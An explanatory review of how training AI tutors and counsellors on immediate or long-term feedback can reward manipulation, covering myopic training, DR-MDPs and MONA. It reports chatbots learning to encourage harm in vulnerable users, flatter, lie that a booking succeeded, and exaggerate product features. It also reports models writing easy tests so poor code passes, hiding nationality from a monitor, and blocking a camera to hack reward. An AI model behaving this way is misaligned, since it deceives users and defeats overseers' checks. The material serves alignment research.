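# Training AI to Help People Change: Immediate Feedback, Long-Term Benefit and the Risk of Manipulation

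## What does immediate feedback miss when the aim is to change a person?

People now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as tutors, counsellors and health coaches. In these jobs the helper succeeds by changing someone. A maths tutor has done well if the student can later solve problems alone, and a therapist has done well if the client copes better months after the sessions end. The person often feels some discomfort while changing. The student struggles with a problem whose answer the tutor could have given, and the client faces a situation they have avoided for years.

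Developers, however, mostly train chatbots on what people think of a reply when they read it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem this creates. People trust mentors, coaches and therapists with their long-term development because these helpers will say unwelcome things, but training a model on approval does little to reward such replies. Training on later feedback might help, but a system can also raise its later ratings by changing the person who gives them. Whether any training signal can reward help without rewarding this kind of manipulation is an open question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

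### Reward, horizon and influence

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure behind ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the developer scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score is the *reward*, and the method is *reinforcement learning*. Rewards can come from checks on correctness and safety, among other sources. A thumbs-up from the user is *immediate feedback*, because it arrives with the reply. An *outcome reward* comes from a later result, such as a test a student takes without help or a score on a symptom questionnaire. Immediate feedback and outcome rewards are both *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what the developer wants.

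A course of lessons has many steps, so the developer also has to decide how many later rewards should count when training reinforces an action. That number is the *horizon*. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out the choice in two equations. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the present action, the other terms are the rewards for later ones, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. If the developer sets γ to zero, everything after r₁ disappears. Each action then stands or falls by its own reward, the horizon is one, and the training is *myopic*.

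*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a system's *influence* as any difference between how a person's preferences develop and how they would have developed had the system done nothing. This definition is neutral, but *manipulation* implies blame, and people disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that definitions draw on four ideas in varying combinations: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it does so as part of something like a plan, whether the person is unaware of the attempt, and whether the person is harmed. Changing a person is not enough to count as manipulation, since a news service that keeps its readers informed also changes their beliefs. As a working definition, manipulation is influence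 that hides its aim or bypasses the person's judgement. For example, a tutor who withholds an answer and explains why is influencing the student but not manipulating them.

### Why a short horizon looked safe

The argument for myopic training is easiest to see in recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees next. Suppose a company scores such a program on how well it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that the score can rise either because the program gets better at predicting or because the users become easier to predict. Training can reinforce this change in the users even if nobody at the company intends it.

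A change in the users raises the program's reward only in later rounds, so training that reinforces the program for the present round alone gives no reward for causing that change. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, in the technical sense that it would score higher if it could. Under their myopic method, the incentive extends only to the present situation and the score for the present action. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) lists shorter horizons among the defences for recommenders, because tastes shift slowly and a system trained on short stretches of interaction cannot detect its effect on them.

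The defence also leaves people free to change. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system that has no incentive to alter anyone's preferences from one that has an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer the system with no incentive, because good arguments and new evidence should be able to change people's minds.

Setting the discount factor γ to zero, so that a learner is trained only on immediate reward, does not always make it behave myopically. In one test, a learner repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round, so a myopic learner should never cooperate, yet some algorithms with γ at zero learned to. Non-myopic behaviour also emerged when an outer loop trained several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Each learner was trained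 only on immediate reward, but the loop selected for performance over the whole interval between replacements. In a simulated news recommender, adding this loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

The same thing could happen to a chatbot if its developer trains it on single replies and then chooses between versions partly by how much people use them. According to OpenAI's account, the company looks at usage patterns, among other things, in small trials before a launch.

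### What the short horizon costs

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes myopic agents as having no incentive to follow long-term plans, or to do something bad in the short term for a later benefit. This is why myopia works as a defence, but it is also a problem for a tutor, because a hard exercise is unpleasant now and useful later. The same is true when a therapist asks a client with panic attacks to walk into a crowded shop.

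Carroll, Foote and colleagues, who formally model changing preferences, point out that if some kind of influence takes at least N steps, an agent with a horizon shorter than N cannot carry it out during training. Their two examples are teaching a user a complex concept and manipulating a user's preferences, and a short horizon prevents both. Losing the beneficial influence may not matter much for a video app, but they observe that such influence may be the main reason for having an educational assistant or therapy chatbot at all.

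Someone still has to work out which actions will help in the long run. Leike and colleagues note that myopic training moves this task, called *credit assignment*, from the algorithm to the person giving feedback, who also becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm. An experienced teacher might be able to do this, and Farquhar and colleagues build on that possibility with *foresighted approval*, an immediate score based on how useful an overseer expects an action to be later. A fourteen-year-old who presses thumbs-up after a homework session isn't making that kind of judgment.

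Training with a horizon of one, where each reply is optimized only for its own reward, does not even keep the replies honest, because flattery can earn that reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot prevent sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, when a single reply is enough to earn the reward.

OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, the company's standard evaluations generally looked good and trial users liked the model, though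 a few expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

Several things changed at once in that update, so we cannot tell from it how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Under this remedy, OpenAI would still measure satisfaction, but over a longer period.

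### A tutor with three possible replies

An invented example, with invented numbers, shows why this may not be enough. A student has ten sessions with an AI tutor and rates each one out of five. In the first session, the tutor can give the answer to a problem, which pleases the student but teaches little. It can give a hint, which annoys the student at first. Or it can build dependence, for example by working through the problem in a private shorthand and saying that other tutors would only confuse the student.

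| Tutor's choice in session one | Rating for session one | Rating for each of the nine later sessions | Total rating over ten sessions | Points gained on an unaided exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer | 5 | 3 | 32 | 2 |
| Give a hint | 3 | 4 | 39 | 10 |
| Build dependence | 4 | 4.5 | 44.5 | 0 |

With a horizon of one session, training reinforces giving the answer. With a horizon of two, the totals are 8 for the answer, 7 for the hint and 8.5 for dependence, and dependence also leads at every longer horizon. The hint never has the highest total. Adjusting γ or otherwise reweighting the sessions does not change this, because the dependent student's rating is higher than the hinted student's in every session.

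Looking further ahead did correct one mistake. With a horizon of four sessions or more, the hint beats giving the answer, because the horizon is then long enough to include the student's later disappointment. But the gain from dependence appeared at a shorter horizon than that.

If the developer replaces the ratings with points gained on an exam that the student sits alone after session ten, the hint earns 10 points, the answer earns 2 and dependence earns none. Training still needs the long horizon, because the exam comes after the last session and fully myopic training would give a choice made in session one no credit for those points. The developer therefore has to decide both what to measure and how far ahead the training looks, and in this example the tutor learns to give the hint only if both decisions are right.

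The numbers were chosen to make the point. They depend on the assumptions that a dependent student is more satisfied, which may or may not be common, and that the tutor has no shortcut for raising the exam score, such as drilling likely questions.

### Alignment myopia

Recommender companies have already tried a longer horizon with much the same kind of measure. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early algorithms optimized for clicks, views and likes, until researchers and platforms saw that these often diverge from users' longer-term interests. They then turned to "long-term value", which in practice mostly meant retention or sustained engagement. Such measures often fail to address addiction, echo chambers and weakened relationships, and can make them worse. A person who cannot stop opening an app counts as a success on retention, just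 as the dependent student does on ratings.

In a 2026 paper, researchers at Google use *alignment myopia* to mean focusing on immediate preferences and giving too little attention to longer-term consequences. This is broader than myopic training, which is a property of the algorithm. A chatbot trained to plan across a whole conversation could still have alignment myopia if its training rewarded only how pleased the user felt at the end.

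Denton and colleagues sort the conflict between present value and later cost into four facets of well-being:

- *Cognitive capacity.* Handing over a task saves effort now, while critical thinking, recall and professional skill may weaken without practice. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise.
- *Social health.* A chatbot can ease loneliness or let someone rehearse a difficult conversation. Constant affirmation may also make other people seem like hard work.
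- *Affective well-being*, meaning a person's emotional life. Comfort is available at any hour, and some users come to depend on it.
- *Identity and agency.* People can explore who they are without fear of judgement, but those who keep replacing their own reflection with the chatbot's guidance may come to distrust their intuition.

In each case, the benefit comes quickly and is easy for a user to report, so a rating captures it, but the harm builds up over many conversations that no single rating covers.

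Denton and colleagues present an argument and a literature review, with no new experiment. Much of the literature concerns the effects of using AI in general, regardless of the reward used in training, and they acknowledge that current training is not the only cause of the harms they list. They also report benefits, including findings that carefully designed AI tutoring can support learning over time and that companion chatbots can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network. The review makes a decent case that satisfaction and later welfare diverge, but it is much weaker as evidence that a different training signal would align them.

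A training signal for long-term benefit would be hard to build. Diary studies and panels that follow people for months do not scale easily, and when someone's life gets better or worse, it is difficult to tell which of a chatbot's behaviours, if any, contributed. Anderson and colleagues add that feedback becomes sparser and noisier over longer periods, so optimisation drifts back towards more plentiful signals, such as engagement.

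Denton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing long-term goals for other people raises the problem of paternalism. They note that what people prefer in the moment may conflict with what is good for them, but standards of well-being vary between people and cultures, so a developer who chooses a long-term measure is choosing among those standards on someone else's behalf. They want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values, but they offer no procedure for deciding these.

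Anderson and colleagues propose, more specifically, that companies offer a mode that aims at long-term well-being and that users switch on themselves. The user would choose whether the system acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. The system would have to give reasons when it pushes back, and the user could overrule it. This suits the student, who knows before the first session that there is an exam to pass, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage may not yet know what a good result would be.

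## Does the length of the training horizon separate teaching from manipulation?

The invented tutor that built dependence scored higher because the student's ratings changed afterwards. The Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, cannot describe this because its reward function never changes. Its other parts are states of the world, actions, and rules for how each action changes the state. Carroll and colleagues extend it to people whose standards shift, in a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). This lets them work out when a system would score higher by changing the person, and how that depends on the horizon.

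### A person who changes

Alongside the state of the world, s, a DR-MDP has a cognitive state, θ. θ includes the person's preferences, beliefs, moods, biases and anything else that affects how they rate what the system does. An action a can change both states, and the model specifies the probability of each next pair (s′, θ′) given the current s, θ and a. Each θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), so the same person can score the same step differently at different times. For example, a student might rate a hard exercise two out of five in September and five out of five in December.

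A recommender trained on clicks gets each score from the person as they are at that moment, and so does a tutor trained on a rating after every session. The total is then

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃; θ₂) + …

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward, one of eight objectives they compare. A system can raise it by serving the person well, or by moving them to a θ under which they give higher scores. In one example, a user gives 5 points when the system leaves them alone and 0 when it intervenes. After an intervention, they give 25 for being left alone and 20 for another intervention. The person prefers to be left alone in both conditions, but if the system stops, they go back to their original ratings, so it has to keep intervening to keep the higher scores. The first intervention loses 5 points compared with doing nothing, but each further one scores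 20, while never intervening scores 5 per step. With a horizon of two or more steps, the best-scoring policy is to intervene at every step except the last, where leaving the person alone scores 25 and there is no later score to lose.

The formal definition of influence compares two probability distributions over the path that θ takes. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences the person if

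P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

where inaction is a policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This covers side effects as well. The program needs no plan to change anyone, provided that its highest-scoring behaviour does so.

Choosing the comparison takes some judgement. For a news recommender, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For a tutor, inaction could mean silence, a textbook or the lesson a human teacher would have given, and the amount of influence would differ in each case.

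### What changes as the horizon grows

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether shorter training horizons prevent influence. Some wanted to keep systems myopic for this reason, while others pointed to one-step systems that still had an incentive to influence people, or to incentives that a longer horizon removed. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement with three separate effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, gives influence more time to make up for initial losses, and exposes the system to losses that come later.

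In their example of later gains making up for an early loss, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a believer, and doing nothing changes him back. The original Bob rates inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. As a believer, he rates inaction at −100 and the content at 100.

| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing conspiracy content at every step |
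|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first step of influence scores 110 points less than doing nothing and each later step scores 90 more, so influence has the higher total from a horizon of three steps. If the developer lets the process run indefinitely and uses a discount factor γ instead of a cut-off, influence has the higher discounted total when γ is above 0.55.

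A misleading clickbait headline, by contrast, earns a higher score at once but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later scores. With a horizon of one round, the recommender does best by showing clickbait to any user who still trusts it, but with a longer horizon it does best by showing news. If the interaction has a fixed length, however, the best policy is to show news until the final round and then clickbait, because there are no later scores to lower. A course of lessons scored only by session ratings has the same weakness in its last session.

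The same kind of influence can be optimal at some training horizons and not at others. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is impossible at a horizon of one, possible but not optimal from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and again not optimal from sixteen on. In another case, which they call contrived, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one. A developer who finds by trial that one horizon is safe has therefore learned little about whether the next longer one is safe.

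Real products also allow many kinds of influence at once. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon might also reward a recommender for getting users into addictive habits. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility as a hypothetical and say it is unsettled whether deployed recommenders learn such strategies.

### When influence must pay

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result (Theorem 1) for finite DR-MDPs with two cognitive states and no randomness. The person starts in one state, and the system can reach a point where a particular action moves them permanently to the other. Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after this change than any policy can earn without ever making it. Then, beyond some horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the change.

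The proof works because reaching the point of change takes a fixed number of steps, so the system's loss on the way is also fixed. After that point its advantage grows with every step, and over a long enough horizon the advantage exceeds the loss. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he can recover, but the arithmetic in his case is similar.

The theorem gives no general figure for how long the horizon must be, and it assumes that the system adds up rewards without discounting them. It applies whether the change is good or bad. A child learning to read fits the conditions fairly well, because the drills are dull, the skill is rarely lost, and life is better with it. Developers who want a tutor to persist through the drills need the same property that gives Bob's recommender its incentive.

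### The same numbers for a conspiracy and a workout

Carroll and colleagues put numbers on the difficulty in a second story. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates the trainer doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. The nudge gets her moving, and once energised she rates nudges at 100 and inaction at −100. She would then want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

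The states, transitions and rewards are the same as Bob's, so any method that uses only these must treat the two people alike, whatever formula it applies to the scores. A horizon of two leaves both of them as they were, and a horizon of three changes both. Teaching someone a complex concept and wearing down their resistance can both take many steps, displease the person early on and please them later.

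Most people would judge the two cases differently, though perhaps not with complete confidence. Carroll and colleagues hesitate over Diana's case, since a person who wants to rest may be entitled to be left alone. The numbers don't capture what makes her case better. Diana can see what a nudge is for, whereas Bob may not realise that the recommendations are changing him, and exercise does her good whether or not she enjoys it.

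The argument is open to challenge here, because a developer could record whether the person knew the system's aim, or whether the content was true, and so give the two cases different states or rewards. Carroll and colleagues concede that their result depends partly on the description leaving out such information, but they doubt that anyone could include all of it in practice. The argument therefore counts against relying on the horizon, or on ratings alone, but does not rule out using a more informative signal.

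### How short is a short horizon?

Repeated retraining, like choosing between versions by how much people use them, can give myopic training a longer horizon than it seems to have. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Each choice is greedy, and the training looks myopic. But the company then repeatedly retrains the predictor on data from the newest version and deploys it. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this loop ends up at the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. In their view, the effective horizon is that of the longest-running measure the system optimises. They add that real recommenders are messier, with poor predictions and changing audiences.

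A chatbot developer could do the same thing by training on a prediction of whether a user will still subscribe next month. Each reply would get an immediate score, but the score would depend on a month of the user's behaviour.

### Targeted manipulation with a horizon of one

The DR-MDP examples are calculations about hypothetical people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained actual language models to see what they would learn. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from one to ten. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the chatbot on both, and then began the next round.

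In the therapy-talk setting, a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence, and the chatbot, which also sees notes on the user's history and character, sends a single reply. Some users were *gameable*, meaning the chatbot could win good ratings from them by harmful means. These users rewarded replies that endorsed what they were tempted to do, and their notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred compassionate replies that still set limits.

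When every user was gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one case, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked for approval to take medicines from work and sell them, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever. When the researchers made only 2% of users gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

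The chatbot could target gameable users without being told who they were. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers replaced the description of character with a favourite colour, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When they made the opening messages identical and allowed a longer conversation, the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the exchange. It was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

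Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect this. When Williams and colleagues ran them, even the most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. The benchmarks average over general questions, but the harmful behaviour appeared only with particular people.

The attempted fixes did little better. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, barely reduced the harm in therapy-talk, though it did improve the benchmark scores. The researchers also had a second model screen out harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In another setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. The chatbot trained without screening learned to say that the booking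 had succeeded, while the one trained with screening learned to talk users out of booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll (2024) gives the example of the chatbot telling a user who wanted film festival tickets that subtitles can be tiring. He compares the process to whack-a-mole, since removing one behaviour leaves the incentive in place.

The chatbot's stated reasons also did not help distinguish teaching from manipulation. When the researchers asked it to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A tutor that withholds an answer for the student's benefit would give the same kind of reason.

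All this came from almost entirely myopic training. The horizon was one exchange in therapy-talk and at most two in the other settings of the main experiments. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm was not significantly higher than in the short runs. They attributed this to a weak training method. The predictions about long horizons therefore remain untested here, but the hope that a short horizon would keep a chatbot safe looks much less plausible.

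Therapy-talk also differs from Bob's case because the conversation ends after one reply. A changed user has no later chance to reward the chatbot, so the chatbot exploits how the user already rates replies. For this reason the researchers prefer the term *feedback gaming* to *tampering*, which suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person. Another of their settings comes closer to changing users' minds. Users were undecided about something risky, such as trying online gambling, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, so more of them went ahead. The simulation then made these users pleased with the result, which raised their next rating. Williams and colleagues call that arrangement unrealistic.

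The main weakness of the evidence is its reliance on simulated users. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains task-performing agents with simulated users, warns that an agent can learn to exploit a simulator's predictable phrasing. When the simulator's replies varied little, the agent's reward rose faster and higher, which the paper interprets as a sign of over-optimisation. In therapy-talk, Williams and colleagues deliberately gave the simulated users an exploitable rating habit, so it remains unclear whether real people rate chatbots that way. They argue that a small minority doing so would be enough for a chatbot to learn to exploit them.

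### Later tests with real people

Meta has since trained a chatbot on reactions from its own users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart emoji, which Meta AI users can attach to any message. The researchers trained two versions of a chatbot using this prediction as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared both with a baseline in a live test of at least a million prompts per version.

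The version with the heavier weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The lighter version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. They also learned to say goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of baseline replies and 2.8% of replies from the heavier version, sometimes when the user had only just said hello.

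This is the clickbait pattern in a real product. The reward covered one message at a time, so the chatbot lost no reward by closing a conversation early. A reward that also counted later messages would have discouraged the goodbyes, but it would have favoured keeping people talking. Han and colleagues found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where asking what is troubling someone may matter most. They broke down the results by type of use, not by users' vulnerability, so the test cannot confirm or refute the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

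In another experiment, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether ratings improve when people see what happened next. They trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products while the customer could not. One assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after a simulated outcome showed the customer whether the purchase met their needs. Language models supplied the training ratings, and the researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people.

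| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, customers could hardly tell the assistants apart. The first had learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming that a television had a resolution it lacked, and the harm became clear only once the outcome was known. Waiting for that outcome removed most of the reward for exaggerating. Liang and colleagues also kept the conversation out of the simulation that produced the outcomes, so the assistant could not improve a result by describing it well.

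But the researchers gave each customer a fixed requirement at the start, so the assistant could change what customers believed about a television but not what they wanted from one. The outcome then corrected any false beliefs. By contrast, a recommender that turns Bob into a believer changes the standard he judges by, so he will give it 100 even if asked afterwards.

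## Can an overseer who looks ahead reward good teaching one step at a time?

Bob's ratings are a poor guide because the recommender has changed him. Someone else could score the recommendation instead, before it has had any effect. An experienced teacher does something similar when she approves of a trainee's hint without waiting for the exam. She has seen many students work from hints like this one, so she expects the student to learn.

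Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), around this kind of judgement. It pairs a short-sighted algorithm with an overseer who looks ahead when scoring its actions. They designed it to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. MONA targets hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. An overseer who checks the steps one at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them.

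### Replacing future rewards with a forecast

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the discounted later rewards, γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, to the reward for the present action. MONA replaces all of those later terms with a single number, which the overseer supplies. For an action a in situation s, training then maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the foresighted approval. The developer lets the model work through a whole task, splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the model on each step as though the task had ended there.

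In the invented tutoring example, suppose a teacher reads the first session and correctly predicts how many exam points each choice will add. Adding her forecasts to the student's ratings gives 5 + 2 = 7 for giving the answer, 3 + 10 = 13 for giving the hint and 4 + 0 = 4 for building dependence. Training therefore reinforces the hint even with a horizon of one.

But the teacher has to recognise that the private shorthand builds dependence. If she mistakes it for a clever memory aid and predicts 10 points, building dependence scores highest, at 14. MONA rewards beneficial influence only as far as the teacher can foresee and understand it. Likewise, a harmful scheme that takes six sessions to work gets no extra reward in session one unless its first step looks like good teaching.

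### Tests with code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks where they expected ordinary training to find a multi-step hack. Two of the tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and gave MONA and ordinary training the same rewards, so that only the horizon differed.

In the first task, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code and is rewarded if the code passes those tests. Another model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. It scored higher on the measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but did worse on the researchers' own tests. A tutor that sets its own quizzes could likewise make them easy enough for students to pass despite poor teaching.

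In the second task, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A matching decision scores 1 and any other scores −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than that while rarely triggering the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It presented a Welsh applicant's finances as sound but questioned the same figures for an otherwise identical English applicant. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

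The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to score once. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. For MONA, the researchers set the approval for each move equal to its long-term value for an agent that behaves as intended. A fully myopic agent then learned to push in a single box. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

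Only Camera Dropbox tested foresight much, and its approval came from an exact calculation that no teacher can make about a student. In the two language-model tasks, the approval was a narrow check on whether the tests were correct or the summary mentioned nationality. Those results show that a short horizon can remove a two-step hack, but they are little evidence of whether an overseer's forecasts can train a model to do something slow and useful.

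*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact calculation of approval with a learned one. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the data released with the original experiment, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. The best run with learned approval also had no hacking, but produced the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases.

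That is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have restored the skill or brought back the hacking. A tutoring company would face the same uncertainty, because teachers cannot score millions of replies by hand and a model trained on their judgements would have to do most of the scoring.

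### What the overseer may look at

Letting the overseer see what happens next can bring the hacking back, as Farquhar and colleagues found in the loan task. They had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to slant its summaries so that nationality would affect the frozen model's decisions without the frozen model detecting it. Training was still myopic, but the approval for the first step now depended on the later result.

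They conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences. They list six ways to produce this approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The tutoring versions here are illustrations.

| How the overseer reaches a score | A tutoring version |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The teacher asks whether this hint would help her prepare the student |
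| Predicts how useful the action is if the AI carries on | The teacher judges the hint without seeing the tutor's later lessons |
| Asks a more powerful predictor | Forecasters read the session and bet on the exam result |
| Finishes the task themselves and scores the result | The teacher gives the remaining lessons, then looks at the exam |
| Lets the AI finish in a simulator | The tutor completes the course with a simulated student |
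| Lets the AI finish in reality | The tutor completes the real course, and the exam result becomes the approval |

The last method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. But a stronger predictor may detect tricks that the overseer misses. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward because the trick works. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

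This advice conflicts with the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which ratings given after a simulated outcome produced much better assistants. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future superhuman systems it will be safer to use foresight and deal with sycophancy by other methods. Rating a tutor in hindsight exposes lessons that looked good but taught nothing, which foresight could miss, but it also rewards any hidden trick that raises the later result.

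### Does perfect approval change anything?

Suppose the overseer could foresee everything. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward that any policy can expect to earn from situation s onwards. If the approval for an action is γV\*(s′), where s′ is the situation it leads to, MONA picks the action with the highest expected value of

r(s, a) + γV\*(s′)

This is the standard condition for the best long-horizon policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with such ideal approval, MONA finds a policy optimal over the full horizon.

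The conversion also works in the other direction. Given any approval function M(s, a), a developer can define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next possible actions a′. Long-horizon training on R then favours the same actions as myopic training on M, because the subtracted term cancels out what the later steps would add.

MONA therefore protects Bob only if the overseer judges actions by something other than his future ratings. With ten steps to go, showing him conspiracy content loses 100 points now and makes 900 available later. Doing nothing earns 10 now and leaves at most 700, which the recommender gets by starting on the conspiracy content one step later. An overseer who forecast Bob's ratings perfectly and approved actions by their total would choose the conspiracy content, by 800 points to 710.

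Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated this equivalence in 2020. Shah was later the senior author of the MONA paper, which cites Ngo's criticism of myopic training. Ngo argued that an overseer who wants a capable agent must work out which outcomes each action leads to and how good they are, so the overseer's approval gives the agent much the same incentives as a reward for those outcomes would. If gaining power helps an agent collect berries, an overseer who approves whatever leads to more berries will approve of gaining power too.

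Ngo also thought that myopic training wastes information. Suppose an agent sends an email. With a long horizon, the overseer can wait to reward the agent until the reply shows how well the email worked, but with a horizon of one, the overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was good.

Shah accepted the equivalence for perfect feedback, and agreed that myopic training need not stop a model from thinking about the long term. But he argued that a small error in a reward function can make a disastrous plan score highest, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to, because the overseer would object on seeing the agent attempt the plan. He gave the example of a boat-racing program that learned to go round in circles collecting points, and said nobody judging its individual moves would have approved them. Ngo replied that a person watching that closely could also have withheld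 the reward. Shah largely agreed, but thought people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

They also disagreed about the burden on the overseer, which Leike and colleagues had named as a drawback of myopic training. Shah answered that someone has to predict the long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action, and that we have little reason to trust the agent to predict them.

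By the end, they agreed that their main dispute was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is new to them. Familiar teaching seems to fit this. A teacher who lets a student try a problem before explaining it is following her craft, which expert scoring rubrics try to write down, and is probably not predicting the effect on exam scores. With an unfamiliar method, she has no such habits, and Ngo's account looks closer to the truth.

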